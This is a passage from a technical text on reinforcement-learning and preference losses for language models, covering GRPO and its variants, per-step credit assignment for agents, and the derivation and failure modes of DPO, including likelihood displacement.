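For language models, the value function is usually another model of about the same size as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the score usually arrives only at the last one. For these reasons, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with the average score of a group of runs. The resulting method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), minimises

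$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big],$$

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}, \qquad D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

The symbols are:

- $G$ is the number of runs on the same input, $y_i$ is the text of run $i$, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens.
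- $s_i$ is the run's score and $A_i$ its advantage, which is the same for every token in the run.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for token $t$ of run $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the clipping limit.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, using both models' probabilities for that token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the simplest version for a compound system, $y_i$ is everything the trained modules generated during the run. Some methods, however, normalise scores separately for each module.

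$D_{i,t}$ is never negative, and over samples from the policy it averages to the KL divergence. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the estimate is 0.14 for the answer to which the policy gives probability 0.9, and 2.39 for the answer to which it gives 0.1. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.37, which matches the KL divergence calculated earlier.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, a $\beta$ of 0.04 and a single update per batch. With a single update, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Apart from the KL penalty, the loss has the same gradient as a weighted supervised loss in which some weights are negative. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

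### The four runs under GRPO

The scores on the mountain question are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Run | Score | Weight in filtered fine-tuning | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Ignoring the division by length, the query that runs A and B share has a total weight of 1.73 − 0.58, or about 1.15, so training makes it more likely even though run B failed. The queries in runs C and D become less likely. In the answering module, training makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely after the useful passages in runs A and B. It also makes "no" less likely after the unhelpful passages in runs C and D, which makes an unsupported "yes" more likely there.

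Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the size of such an update when scores are pass or fail, leaving out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length. If $k$ of the $G$ runs pass, the update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{g}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{g}_{\text{fail}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{g}_{\text{pass}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{fail}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the passing and failing runs. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. It is 0.433 for the mountain question and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the runs pass.

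### Why many recipes drop the KL penalty

Developers originally used the penalty with reward models, which are reliable mainly on text similar to their training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a program that checks answers does not have this weakness, so the policy can safely move further from the reference model. Setting $\beta$ to zero also saves the memory and computation the reference model would use. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds that training on long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point anyway. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), two methods for models that use tools, also leave out the penalty, and *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration.

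The argument about checkers concerns only the accuracy of the score. The penalty also helps to preserve the model's other abilities, which a mathematics checker does not measure. A checker can still make mistakes or reward shortcuts.

### Groups with equal scores

In GRPO, if all the runs in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL penalty to the loss. Filtered fine-tuning also has nothing to train on when every run fails, but it can still train on the runs when they all pass.

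For a system that passes with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ runs in a group get the same score is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With $p = 0.25$ and four runs, it is 32%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts at each. They calculated that 59% of groups of four would have equal scores, as would 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the model succeeded on every attempt or on none, so a larger group is unlikely to help.

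*DAPO* includes a remedy called dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which all or none of the runs pass and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The terms of the loss stay the same. The researchers added their changes one at a time, with dynamic sampling last. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the recipe, though the gain might have been different in another order.

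*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling needs more runs. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, it needed 3.5 times as many. *DAPO* reports that training nevertheless reached the same accuracy sooner, and argues that the longest runs usually determine how long sampling takes. That argument covers only time, and if each search in a compound system costs money, the discarded runs add to the bill.

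### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each input counts. If one run in a group of eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, whereas the advantages in an evenly split group are only +1 and −1. Without the division, the numbers would be −0.875 and ±0.5. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. Its corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the division:

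$$A_i = s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G).$$

A group with one failure in eight runs does not dominate training, even when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. By Bay and Yearick's formula, its multiplier under GRPO is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group. Dr. GRPO omits the division, and its multipliers are the squares of these, 0.11 and 0.25. The lopsided group therefore has 66% of the even group's multiplier under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

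With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the plain success rate $p$, while GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO thus weights a small improvement in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for an input the system solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. Maximising $\log p$, as filtered fine-tuning can, gives weights of 2 and 100 for the same inputs. GRPO gives hard inputs less extra weight than the logarithm does, but it also gives extra weight to inputs the system almost always solves.

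Bay and Yearick treat the division as a choice of objective. Its effect on real data depends on the size of the group. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The hardest quarter of problems in that simulation reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from GRPO's larger updates, since its multiplier is at least twice as big. Each problem in the simulation had its own adjustable number, so the results could not show how learning on one problem affects another.

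### Dividing by length

GRPO divides each run's total by its length, so a token in a long run counts for less. A failed run with an advantage of −0.58 is weighted −0.058 per token if it has 10 tokens and −0.0058 if it has 100. This favours long wrong answers and short right ones. In a compound system, a run also gets longer when it calls more modules, so a failed run that keeps searching receives a weaker penalty per token than one that stops early.

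Dr. GRPO replaces $1/|y_i|$ with a constant, such as one over the maximum length. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token in the group has the same weight:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i \sum_t.$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from MATH problems. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the scores had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The loss may also explain some of the growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which researchers often read as a sign of developing reasoning. All five open-source versions of PPO that the paper examined also divide by response length, although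 PPO's formula does not.

In *DAPO*, the new divisor raised the AIME score only from 41% to 42%, but it made training more stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends switching to Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy does not improve.

### Clipping by token or by run

Clipping at a fixed ratio restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. *DAPO* found that this reduces variety and raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. If a rare token reached the limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. *DAPO* kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero.

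*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, replaces the separate ratios with one ratio for the whole run:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a three-token run has a positive advantage and token ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 1.0. GRPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ clips the first token and trains on the other two. The geometric mean is about 1.105, so GSPO with the same limits would train on all three tokens and multiply each token's gradient by 1.105. The root keeps long runs from exceeding the limits too easily. Without it, a 1,000-token run in which each token became 0.1% more likely would have a ratio of about 2.7.

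GSPO applies one correction for old data to the whole run because the score also belongs to the whole run. Lambert adds that ratios for single tokens are often numerically unstable. But the clipping may matter more than the correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GSPO's clipping, both with and without the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *HISPO* (2026) notes another limitation, which is that GSPO gives every part of a long run the same correction, even if the model has changed much more in one part than in another.

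### One advantage for every token

All these methods still give a run one advantage and apply it to every token. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, argues that this becomes a problem as runs get longer. A solution to a school mathematics problem may have about 500 tokens, while runs with many tool calls often have 100,000 to 500,000. If such a run scores poorly, a wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it.

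Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, measured the opposite error, giving credit to bad steps in successful runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. About 40% of the actions in successful runs were unreasonable, meaning they matched no valid step in a graph built from known solutions. In one ALFWorld task, adding four unreasonable actions to the history without changing the state of the household reduced the success rate from 82% to 58% over 50 continuations.

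The correction sets the advantage of unreasonable actions to zero in runs with positive advantages. In failed runs, it penalises an action more heavily if many of the steps from that point on made no progress. The correction raised the success rate by up to 16.7 percentage points over GRPO, but building the graph requires known solutions.

Another approach, GiGPO, compares steps from different runs that started from the same observation:

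$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \frac{g_t - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)},$$

where $g_t$ is the score that followed step $t$, discounted for delay, and the mean and standard deviation cover the matching steps. Suppose a single model writes both the query and the answer in the mountain example. At the answering step, runs A and B have the same passages, so their step-level advantages are +1 and −1. At the query step, all four runs start from the same question, and the advantages are the same as GRPO's. Run B's good query still gets −0.58, because GiGPO matches situations and not actions.

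*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two kinds of advantage:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{run}}_t + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda_t$, which is separate from PPO's $\lambda$, is larger when the model's response was less probable than usual for that run. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.9% of the time with run-level advantages alone and 84.6% with step-level advantages alone. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and the adaptive one 96.9%. Shuffling the adaptive weights among the steps reduced success to 88.5%, which suggests that their placement matters. The evidence is stronger for mixing than for adapting the mixture, since adapting it gained only about five tasks out of 128 over the best fixed mixture, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single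 training run.

Two other methods from 2026 multiply the run's advantage by a weight for each part of the run. In one of them, Li, Huang and colleagues' *GEAR* (2026), a copy of the model receives the correct answer and computes a probability for each token the model wrote. A number $d_t$ between 0 and 1 measures how much less likely the token is under the copy than under the model. Before a final rescaling, the weight is $1 - d_t$ in runs with positive advantages and $d_t$ in runs with negative ones. Tokens that are much less likely under the copy are therefore reinforced less in the positive runs and penalized more in the negative ones. After a token whose probability differs greatly between the model and the copy, the following tokens share the same weight until the model reaches another point of high uncertainty.

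In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the model cite the earlier turns it considers important. A turn cited only in successful runs gets extra credit, and one cited only in failed runs gets a larger penalty, provided at least two runs agree. If both kinds of run cite a turn, its weight stays at 1. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, accuracy was 8.5 points higher than with the best competing method for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter model. The test has only 83 questions, so the gains are about seven and five questions.

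Low probability, disagreement with an informed copy and the model's own citations are indirect signs of which steps mattered. Zhang defines a step's credit more directly, as the difference in the final score when one restores the exact situation and substitutes another action. Without this comparison, one may not be able to tell from the text of past runs even whether an action helped or hurt. But the comparison requires additional runs from the restored situation.

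### The cost of fresh runs

Training requires repeated sampling because each batch of runs soon becomes outdated. In *DAPO*, each round samples 16 runs on each of 512 problems (8,192 runs of up to 20,480 tokens each) and uses them for 16 updates. Dynamic sampling also generates runs that it discards, which add to this total. The ALFWorld experiment with adaptive mixing used 128 runs per update, each with up to 50 steps. Each iteration took about 372 seconds, so 300 updates would take about 31 hours, even for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

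If every run must finish before an update can begin, the longest run delays the whole batch. Yin and colleagues avoid the wait by sampling and training at the same time. Some runs then come from a slightly older version of the model, so the ratio and its limits matter more.

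## Direct-preference losses, which compare runs in pairs

Unlike reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of fresh runs, a direct-preference loss can train on runs that developers collected beforehand, as long as they can pair a better run with a worse one on the same input. The best-known direct-preference loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an objective that reinforcement learning also uses, the expected score minus a KL penalty.

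### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

For an input $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the score, or reward, of output $y$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, write out the KL divergence and divide by $\beta$, which puts everything inside one logarithm:

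$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all outputs do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

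The objective divided by $\beta$ then equals $\log Z(x) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^{*}$ maximizes the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and their scores are 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to 0.73 with $\beta = 1$, to 0.88 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to more than 0.9999 with $\beta = 0.1$.

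Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the score instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

On this reading, any policy is the best policy for some score, and its log-ratio to the reference model gives that score up to a term that depends only on the input.

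The next step links scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, each output wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for both outputs, cancels.

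What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Let $y_w$ be the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$ and minimising the negative log-probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

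Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ is an output's log-ratio to the reference model, and the difference $m_\theta$ is the margin. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair's loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

For a compound system, the output is a whole run, and each log-ratio is a sum over the texts that the trained modules generated. SysDPO, the system-level version of DPO, starts from this sum.

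DPO needs less memory than PPO with a reward model. The PPO pipeline keeps four models in memory at once, and DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

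Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the same weight. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ makes this weight large when the margin $m_\theta$ is negative, meaning that the policy ranks the pair wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.88 at a margin of −20, 0.5 at 0, 0.12 at 20 and 0.007 at 50, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute little to the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

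The margin measures a change from the reference model, so it can be positive even when the preferred output is less likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.4. The margin is now 0.92, but the model is still 20 times as likely to write the rejected output. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) mentions that DPO is commonly criticized for failing to reverse such preferences.

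Long outputs need a smaller $\beta$ because the margin adds up over tokens. If the log-ratio rises by only 0.05 for each token of a 1,000-token preferred output, and the rejected output stays the same, the margin is 50. At $\beta = 0.1$ the pair then contributes almost nothing, but at $\beta = 0.01$ its weight factor is still 0.38. For long mathematical reasoning, Yan and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.2.

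### Turning scores into pairs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says DPO's main drawback is that it needs preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods can use any score. To use DPO on scored runs, developers must first turn the runs into preference pairs, which they can do in several ways.

Developers can use every pair of runs with different scores. Eight runs on one input give up to 28 pairs. If the scores are pass or fail and $k$ of $G$ runs pass, there are $k(G-k)$ pairs, which is 16 when four of eight runs pass and 7 when only one does. Inputs of medium difficulty therefore give the most pairs and count the most in training, unless developers limit the number of pairs per input.

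The alternative is to form one pair per input. Pairing the best run with the worst gives the widest gap in score, but the worst runs may all fail in the same obvious way. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text games such as twenty questions and Wordle. For each game, they paired the run that succeeded in the fewest turns with a lower-scoring run, chosen at random to keep the data varied. The lower-scoring run had either failed or taken substantially more turns, so the rule also imposed a minimum gap. The UltraFeedback preference dataset pairs its responses in a similar way.

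Tied runs make no pair. An input whose runs all have the same score therefore contributes nothing, as in GRPO without a KL penalty.

Pairing also discards the size of the gap between two runs' scores. Suppose three runs score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10. They make three pairs, with gaps of 0.02, 0.80 and 0.78, and DPO treats all three alike. Requiring a minimum gap of 0.05 would remove the first pair, but a gap of 0.1 would still count as much as a gap of 0.8.

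The Bradley–Terry model can in principle recover the size of a gap from how often each side wins. If many people compared the runs that scored 0.90 and 0.88, their votes would split almost evenly, and the fitted gap would be small. A program that compares the two recorded scores picks the same winner every time, so the data make a near-tie look like a certain win. If the scores contain random errors, the pairs with the smallest gaps are the most likely to be ranked in the wrong order.

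### Three pairs from the mountain question

Run A passed on the mountain question and runs B, C and D failed, so there are three pairs, with A as the preferred run in each. All the margins start at 0, so the pairs have equal weight. Together they push run A up three times and each other run down once. The GRPO advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 have the same ratio of about 3 to −1, so the first update points in the same direction as GRPO's, apart from the division by length.

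Runs A and B share a query, so the query's log-ratio cancels in the margin. This pair therefore trains only the answering module, to write "yes" instead of "no" after the useful passages. Run B's wrong answer doesn't make its good query less likely. The other two pairs train both modules, making the good query more likely than the bad ones. They also make "no" less likely after the unhelpful passages, as GRPO does.

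The weights soon differ. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training has changed the probabilities as follows:

- The good query has gone from 0.4 to 0.6, and the queries in runs C and D from 0.1 to 0.05 each.
- After the useful passages, "yes" has gone from 0.5 to 0.7 and "no" from 0.5 to 0.3.
- After the unhelpful passages, "no" has gone from 0.5 to 0.4.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
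| Any pair at the start | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| A over C | 1.66 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| A over D | 1.66 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The pair with the shared query now has almost twice the weight of each other pair. Its margin has grown more slowly because only the answers contribute to it.

### Score-DPO, which puts the scores back

*Score-Flow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restores some of the information that pairing discards. It trains an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to design a compound system for each problem. The model writes a short Python program that calls ready-made modules, such as a programmer, a reviewer and an operator that picks the best of several solutions. The modules use GPT-4o-mini, which is not trained.

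In each of three rounds, the model writes eight programs per problem, and each program gets a score between 0 and 1. For mathematics and coding, the score is the share of three attempts that solve the problem. For question answering, it is the overlap between the program's answer and the correct one. All pairs of programs with unequal scores go into the training pool. The method's loss, Score-DPO, differs from DPO in two ways.

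Score-DPO samples pairs in proportion to the cube of the score gap. A pair with a gap of 0.80 is 64,000 times as likely to be sampled as one with a gap of 0.02. When scores are based on three attempts, a pair in which one program succeeds every time and the other never does is 27 times as likely to be sampled as a pair that differs by one success.

The scores also enter the loss itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_w\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - (1 - s_l)\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big),$$

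where $\ell_\theta$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. For the pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.88, the factors are 0.90 and 0.12, so training raises the better output and barely lowers the other, which is also good. For 0.90 against 0.10, both factors are 0.90. If every score is 0 or 1, both factors are 1 and every gap is the same, and the method reduces to plain DPO. It would change nothing on the mountain question.

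The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in DPO because it has the same coefficient on both sides. With the new factors, the coefficients are equal only if the two scores add up to 1, so the loss no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective and the support for it is experimental.

Wang and colleagues compared the two losses within the same pipeline. The figures are the percentages of test problems solved.

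| Test | Task | DPO | Score-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| DROP | Questions | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| MBPP | Coding | 82.9 | 84.7 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Average | | 83.2 | 85.3 |

Score-DPO was better on five tests and equal on one. Each figure averages three evaluations, but these averages do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The consistency across tests is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

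The paper's headline improvement of 8.2% is over the average of eight competing methods. Its method beats the best of them, AFlow, which searches for one good program per dataset, by 4.7 points. Plain DPO in the same pipeline accounts for 2.6 of those points, and using the scores adds the other 2.1.

Wang and colleagues also varied the exponent on the score gap. Accuracy on MATH was 61.4% with the square, 64.4% with the cube and 59.2% with the hundredth power, which in effect keeps only the pairs with the widest gaps. Accuracy with the hundredth power was lower than with plain DPO, so the pairs with smaller gaps carry useful information. These accuracies were measured on test problems, so if they guided the choice of the cube, the reported gain is somewhat too high. No experiment separated the effect of the sampling from that of the factors in the loss.

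### When the preferred output becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. If the preferred output's log-probability drops from −2 to −3 and the rejected output's drops from −2 to −6, the margin grows by 3, even though the preferred output's probability falls from 0.14 to 0.05. The lost probability must go to outputs outside the pair, and the data contain no information about those outputs.

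Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it in a very small setting, where a model read one statement and answered in one word whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

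| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the probability went to another spelling of the same word, which is harmless. In the other rows, much of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

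This happens because of how a model computes its next word. The model represents the text so far as a vector, and each word in its vocabulary also has a vector. It scores each word by taking the inner product of the two, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's, so whatever the two words' vectors have in common cancels.

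A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first coordinate measures how negative a word is. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, 1). A step of that size changes the raw numbers by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become about 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The loss falls because "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

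For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \|h_w\|^2,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected outputs. A higher score means a more similar pair. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the further the preferred outputs' log-probability fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. Counting the edits needed to turn one output into the other, an earlier suggestion, did not predict the falls.

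The effect can make training produce the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe requests and trained the model to prefer refusals. The share of requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

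Other researchers have proposed different causes. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a rejected output moves probability to whatever the model already considers most likely. The earlier calculation with three candidate words is a small case of it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that some decline is inevitable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs first, so these outputs resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log-ratio equals

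$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0,$$

so any movement of the policy lowers it. But preferred outputs are a selection of the better samples, and the average over a selection can rise. Razin and colleagues' results with dissimilar pairs show that it sometimes does, and they also found displacement in models without the initial fine-tuning.

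A fall in the probability of the preferred outputs is not always harmful. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on chat data and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other models. Neither a higher probability of the preferred outputs nor a wider margin reliably led to better answers. A slightly lower probability was associated with more varied text and often with better results. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one may go to another. A mathematics problem, however, has few correct solutions, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

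### Repairs for displacement

The most common repair adds the supervised loss on the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

The extra term penalises any fall in the preferred output's probability. Tajwar and colleagues used it with $\alpha = 1$, dividing the supervised part by the number of tokens. Shi and colleagues say that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron did something similar.

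In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. The problem returned when they kept more than 15% of the pairs, so the filter has to discard most of the data. They also advise collecting pairs whose two responses differ more. In a compound system, a passing run and a failing run may differ in only a few words. Identical text before the first difference cancels in the margin, but similar text after it does not.

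*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length and includes the supervised term. The preferred outputs kept most of their probability, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside the training data. The experiments did not include a version without the supervised term, so they do not show how much the term helped preserve that probability.

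Another repair, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), changes the derivation by replacing the KL divergence with other measures of how far the policy has moved. One of the resulting losses is called SquaredDPO. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on preferences between summaries, some preferred outputs became less likely in the first pass through the data. Under DPO, 99.99% of these became even less likely in the second pass, compared with 10.91% under SquaredDPO. This is strong evidence that SquaredDPO limits displacement, though the percentages do not measure summary quality.

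### When one side always wins

Suppose judges prefer output $y$ to output $y'$ 80% of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, which gives a margin $m$ of 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. If judges always prefer $y$, no finite margin minimizes the loss. It keeps falling as the margin grows, and approaches zero only as the probability of $y'$ goes to zero.

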